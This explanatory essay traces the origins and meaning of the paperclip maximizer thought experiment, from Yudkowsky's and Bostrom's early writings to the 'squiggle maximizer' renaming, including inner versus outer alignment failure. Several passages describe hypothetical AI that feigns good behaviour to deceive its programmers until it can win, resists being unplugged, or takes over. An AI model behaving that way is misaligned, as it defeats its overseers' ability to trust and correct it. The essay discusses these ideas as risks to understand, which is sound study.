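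Yudkowsky also argued that the plan would fail even if the AI learned exactly which human expressions count as smiles. A powerful AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. While it was weak, it would seem to behave well because pleasing its programmers was its only way to produce smiles. One commenter corrected this explanation, pointing out that if the AI values every smile equally, the few it gets from its programmers are trivial beside the number it could manufacture later. An AI able to see that far ahead would behave well mainly to deceive them, and might even claim to have grasped the morality behind their training. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2003, when he wrote that the machine would wait until it calculated that it could win.

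A story from the same month, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, reverses the point of view. Its characters care above all about making heaps of pebbles of the correct sizes, and some are confident that any sufficiently intelligent machine will do the same. Readers can see that it need not, and Yudkowsky hoped they would recognise in the characters their own confidence that a superintelligence would share human values. Paperclips appear in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, his September post about the doubts he still had in 2001.

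*The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, which Yudkowsky posted on 3 September 2008, gives the paperclip maximizer a different role. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The usual version has two criminals deciding whether to betray each other, and asks readers to imagine caring only about their own prison sentence. Yudkowsky thought most people cannot really do this, because they feel some sympathy for the other prisoner or some attachment to fairness. They may therefore prefer mutual cooperation to getting away with a betrayal, which would make their choice easier than the one the game describes.

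His version removes the sympathy. Billions of people have a fatal disease that only a certain substance can cure. Humans can produce it only by working with a paperclip maximizer from another universe, which wants the same substance for paperclips. Each side has one chance to seize more than its share, but doing so destroys some of the supply. The two sides will never meet again, and the machine cares only about paperclips in its own universe, so humans cannot bribe it with paperclips in ours.

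| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 million lives saved, 2 paperclips | no lives saved, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 million lives saved, no paperclips | 1 million lives saved, 1 paperclip |

If the machine cooperates, humans save 3 million lives by defecting and 2 million by cooperating. If it defects, they save 1 million by defecting and none by cooperating. Defecting therefore always saves another million people, and it likewise always gains the machine one more paperclip. But if both sides defect, they end up with 1 million lives and one paperclip, when they would have had 2 million lives and two paperclips by cooperating.

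Cooperating with a human opponent would be easier, because we might care about his losses or be reluctant to betray him. Yudkowsky specified that this machine feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and no pain if we betray it. Most people would think it right to betray the machine to save another million lives, even if it had cooperated, and it seems outrageous that anyone should die for a paperclip. That outrage does not change the game, because each player's choice depends only on how that player ranks the four outcomes, and the machine prefers three paperclips to two as firmly as we prefer saving 3 million lives to saving 2 million. Yudkowsky asked readers who prided themselves on cooperating in the ordinary version what they would do in this one.

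The next day he extended the game to several rounds in *The Truly Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Under classical game theory, if both players know how many rounds there will be, they should defect in the last one, since nothing comes after it. That leaves no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Over a hundred rounds with the payoffs above, the players would save 100 million people by defecting throughout and 200 million by cooperating throughout. Yudkowsky doubted that a theory that leads players to the smaller number should be called rational.

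In these two posts the paperclip maximizer has about as much influence over the result as humanity does, whereas earlier versions had overwhelming power. Yudkowsky used it because its preferences are simple and have nothing in common with ours.

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would leave everyone else behind, an event they called "foom". They were debating an assumption of the best-known version of the paperclip story, in which one machine becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. Yudkowsky thought a single project could get that far ahead if its AI improved its own design. Hanson expected progress to come from many projects that copied and traded with one another, as in the rest of the economy, so that none would pull far ahead.

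If Hanson was right, a machine that wanted only paperclips would probably have to buy its steel and obey laws that others could enforce. It could be a minor problem even if it were just as indifferent to people. But slower progress does not remove the danger altogether. LessWrong's entry on the paperclip maximizer describes a society that gradually hands more of its work to machines, until an AI of fairly modest general intelligence could take over the rest with one narrow trick.

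## Who thought of it first, and what was it meant to show?

Until at least 2022, LessWrong's wiki entry credited Bostrom with the first description of a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky says that he was probably the first to use the example, and that he meant something different from the story most people tell. Either claim could be true without the other. He might have been first but meant an ordinary paperclip-making machine, or he might have had a more unusual idea and borrowed the paperclips from Bostrom.

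### The claim to priority

Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed to have thought of the paperclip example first. In a February 2018 podcast, Sam Harris asked him whether it came from Bostrom or somebody else. "As far as I know, it's me," he answered, before adding that it "could still be Bostrom" (MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”*, 2018). He had asked somebody if they remembered who it was, and that person had searched the archives of the mailing list where the idea plausibly began. If it did begin there, Yudkowsky was the first to write "paperclips". His claim therefore rested more on that search than on any memory of inventing the example.

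In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find a message he believed he had sent to an email list, "probably Extropians or SL4". He remembered it as the first place he wrote about losing control of an AI's utility function, whose "most efficient fulfiller" then turned out to be "tiny molecules shaped like paperclips". His message of 11 March 2003 doesn't match this description, because it mentions paperclips but not molecules or a loss of control. Nobody seems to have found the message he described.

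A LessWrong commenter later had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, research the question and posted its report. Claude searched the archives of the Extropians list and of SL4, which has 21,302 messages, and found no mention of paperclips before March 2003.

The report's main dates are well supported. The list's archive gives the date of Yudkowsky's message, and Bostrom's web page confirms the year and volume of the proceedings. But the search missed an exchange between Yudkowsky and Keith Henson on SL4 in February 2004. One of Yudkowsky's messages quotes Henson's reply to an earlier one, so the search seems to have missed at least three messages there. It could just as easily have missed one from 2002. Henson also wrote "paper clips" as two words, which a search for "paperclip" would not catch. And if Yudkowsky remembers the molecules correctly but not what he compared them to, searching for paperclips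 will not find the message.

Yudkowsky is the first person known to have used the example in public, since his March message appeared nearly five months before Bostrom's paper went online, but this doesn't show that he invented it. Bostrom must have written the paper before the conference opened in July, and he may have started it in 2002. His reference list weakly suggests that he wrote it in 2003, because it gives that year for *Creating Friendly AI*, which the Singularity Institute had published in June 2001. He is unlikely to have written "2003" in 2002, but he could have compiled the references last or changed them for the web version.

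Bostrom belonged to the Extropians list and could have read Yudkowsky's message in March. Yudkowsky could equally have read a draft of the paper or heard the example from Bostrom. One LessWrong user thought the quotations made Bostrom look like the source, because Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips without context, as if they were already familiar. This is weak evidence, because an AI that makes endless paperclips is easy to understand without explanation, and people often make up examples in passing. The same user allowed that Bostrom might have misinterpreted an earlier idea of Yudkowsky's from a private conversation.

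Yudkowsky and Bostrom seem more likely to have got the example from a conversation than to have come up with it independently, though Claude's report suggested the latter and it is possible. They had been arguing about the goals of superintelligent machines since 1998, and Bostrom was reading Yudkowsky's work closely enough to cite it. It would be quite a coincidence if both had then settled on paperclips within five months. The idea could have started with either of them or with a third person. For a time, LessWrong's entry traced the example to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", but an editor later replaced this with a reference to the Extropians list.

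Bostrom's paper credits nobody for the paperclip example, and the LessWrong users who have argued about its origin quote no later statement from him. He was the guest in a live text chat on SL4's channel on 18 September 2003, which confirms that he was in touch with Yudkowsky's circle. But his paper had been online for about six weeks by then, so the chat cannot explain how both men came to write about paperclips.

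### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

Yudkowsky's second claim depends on a distinction that AI researchers named only later. In an outer alignment failure, the designers give the AI the wrong goal and it pursues that goal. LessWrong's current wiki entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, gives the example of an AI that could achieve its goal of eliminating cancer by instantly vaporizing all humans. Its designers wanted healthy people, but the goal they gave it concerns only cancer.

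In an inner alignment failure, an AI ends up with a different goal from the one its designers were aiming at. Suppose they train an AI by rewarding it whenever a patient actually recovers. An AI that cares about recoveries will do well in training, but so will one that cares about some pattern in the hospital's data that usually accompanies them. If training produces the second kind, that AI will have no reason to help patients once it can create the pattern directly. Human evolution is a rough parallel. Natural selection favoured traits that left more descendants, but it produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception to avoid having children.

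The popular paperclip story, in which someone tells an AI to make paperclips and it obeys too well, is an outer alignment failure. Yudkowsky told Harris that he had instead been worried about an AI that ends up with "a randomly rolled utility function". The outcome that scores highest on this function happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. He repeated this in a tweet in December 2018, blaming "utter alignment failure". He tweeted about it again on 27 October 2022, this time mentioning inner alignment. A LessWrong user who discussed that tweet took him to mean that the builders were aiming for a more useful goal and the AI ended up pursuing paperclips instead.

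The molecules come from a calculation about efficiency. In the December tweet, Yudkowsky wrote of "maximum utility per gram". Suppose an AI has M grams of matter and wants as many copies as possible of some object. If each copy weighs m grams and is worth v to the AI, it can make M/m copies, with a total value of

M × v / m

The AI gets the most value from a given amount of matter by making the object with the highest value per gram. An office paperclip weighs about a gram, while a shape made of 5,000 carbon atoms weighs about 10^−19 grams. If the AI valued them equally, it would get about 10^19 times as much value per gram by making the tiny shapes. It would prefer large objects only if their value grew faster than their weight. People would be in the same danger either way, since an AI making giant mechanical clocks could also use their atoms.

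Yudkowsky called the popular version a distortion. In MIRI's transcript, he argues that AI with general abilities will come from a laboratory dedicated to building it. He does not expect a paperclip factory's control system to develop such abilities suddenly, just as the first aeroplane did not assemble itself in a junk heap. Nor does he expect the people in that laboratory to be "dumb enough" to ask for paperclips, an idea he compares to Hollywood plots that need somebody to be stupid. He thinks the real difficulty is the technical one of getting an AI to have a particular goal, keep it and carry it out in the real world. If the designers fail, he argues, the AI will do something random.

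This argument rules out a foolish order, but not other outer alignment failures. Yudkowsky thought that Bill Hibbard's plan for an AI that made people happy would produce tiny mannequins, which Hibbard never asked for. Paperclip-like molecules could result from the same kind of mistake, in which sensible people specify a goal that has an absurd best solution. The phrase "utter alignment failure" covers that case too. Yudkowsky's 2018 statements therefore establish that he did not mean an AI ordered to make paperclips, but not that he specifically meant an inner failure.

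### What the early texts support

In his March 2003 message, Yudkowsky doesn't say what caused the machine to have its goal, but the message partly fits what he told Harris about the occasion. He remembered answering someone who asked what right we have to constrain minds smarter than ours, when whatever they create will be worthwhile. In the message he did reject a reassuring picture of what such minds would be like.

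A message about molecular paperclips is harder to find. In February 2004, when he and Henson were discussing ordinary paperclips, Yudkowsky remarked that anyone who wants something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". This implies that the builder chooses the goal, but it was a dry aside in an argument about something else and is weak evidence. Tiny objects appear in his other examples from those years, the mannequins of May 2003 and the molecular smiley faces of 2004, and he may have merged them with the paperclips in his memory. He admitted in 2008 that he was unsure of the order of events in this period, and even of the years. He may also be right, in which case the message could still be in an archive or somebody's old inbox.

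His claim that he was worried about designers losing control of an AI's goals matches what he said at the time. In 2003 he told Ben Goertzel that an AI would almost never turn out moral by chance, and in 2004 he wrote that people who chose a foolish goal would usually fail to give an AI even that goal. But no known text from those years uses paperclips to make the point.

Bostrom's phrase about programmers who "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" fits either kind of failure, but the rest of his paper leans towards the outer kind. He wrote in his abstract that it would be "up to the designers" to specify the machine's original motivations, and he recommended giving it an explicit top goal. If designers can write a goal directly into a machine, the most likely way for it to get the wrong goal is that they write the wrong one. So readers who understood the paperclips as an outer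 alignment failure could have got that idea from Bostrom without distorting Yudkowsky.

Both men first mentioned paperclips to illustrate what is now called the orthogonality thesis, not to explain how a machine might get such a goal. The example illustrates the thesis equally well however the machine got its goal.

Yudkowsky still used the example this way in 2018. He told Harris that people who greatly respect intelligence ask why such a clever machine would make only paperclips. To answer them, he imagined a visitor from another dimension who pays our civilization a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. We would work out how to make a great many, and we would remember to grow food and do scientific research along the way. A machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake could plan just as well. It would only need to keep working out which actions lead to the most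 paperclips, which is a question of fact, and then take them. Harris accepted that such a mind was possible, although he thinks intelligence and good values converge in some respects.

People who think of AI as a lifeless tool have the opposite reaction, according to Yudkowsky. They readily believe that a machine might go on making paperclips forever, but not that it could become powerful enough to matter. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson had told Harris that he would simply unplug it or shoot it. Yudkowsky replied that if Tyson were in the machine's place, and smarter than the person holding the gun, he would not start by making threats.

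Yudkowsky and others also leave out how the machine came to have its goal in a separate LessWrong entry. They define a paperclip maximizer as an agent that takes whatever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. Its utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each one lasts, so one paperclip that lasts a thousand years counts as much as a thousand that last one year. The definition covers both a machine whose designers asked for paperclips and one whose designers wanted something else.

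### From paperclips to squiggles

The main wiki entry has changed more. In the older version, LessWrong's editors wrote that Bostrom "first described" the machine, and that paperclips made a good illustration because nobody was likely to build one and the goal carried little emotional weight. Between the 2022 copy and April 2023, an editor renamed the machine a "squiggle maximizer" and changed what it collected to "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". A new historical note stated as fact that the intended lesson was originally inner alignment failure. Someone later softened this to "Yudkowsky has since stated" and credited him with the first mention.

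The current version was last edited on 5 April 2023, and the revision is only partial. The machine's goal is now squiggles, but a few lines later it improves its own intelligence to produce more paperclips. LessWrong's editors also kept Bostrom's words about turning the Earth and then space into "paperclip manufacturing facilities", which a machine with the goal of making molecular squiggles would have no reason to build.

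Several readers objected to the new name. One argued that the paperclip maximizer and the squiggle maximizer are different ideas with different lessons, and that any shared origin is "just etymology" and does not determine what the words mean now. Another complained that the editors had removed the familiar concept from the record and relabelled old posts about it. The entry also indexes posts, and those now listed under "Squiggle Maximizer" include *Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip maximizer*, from 2012, and two about a computer game in which the player makes paperclips.

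One reader called the familiar story a good way to introduce newcomers to the subject, even though nobody expects events to follow it exactly. Another defended it as a lesson in how hard it is to say precisely what we want. A measure that normally tracks something we care about can stop doing so when a powerful system pushes it to an extreme, even if the people who chose the measure were not stupid.

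The argument for "squiggle" is that nobody would order molecular squiggles. People use paperclips, so readers naturally assume that somebody ordered them, and conclude that the remedy is to give more careful orders. "Squiggle" instead leads readers to ask how an AI could acquire a goal that no one chose. That question is more pressing for systems whose builders train them than for ones with a goal written into their code. This is a good reason to have a second term, but people can still use the first, as Yudkowsky himself did in 2003.

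The new name can also make the example sound like a prediction. One reader had seen no argument that molecular squiggles were more likely than paperclips or anything else. The calculation about value per gram partly answers this, since it suggests that many goals would favour small objects in enormous numbers. But it assumes that the AI values each additional copy as much as the last. An AI that cared about variety, or about the arrangement of the whole, might build something far more complicated that was still worthless to us. Another reader asked whether every superintelligence with an inner alignment failure would have to be a squiggle maximizer. If the goal is random, as Yudkowsky describes it, a squiggle maximizer is only one possibility.
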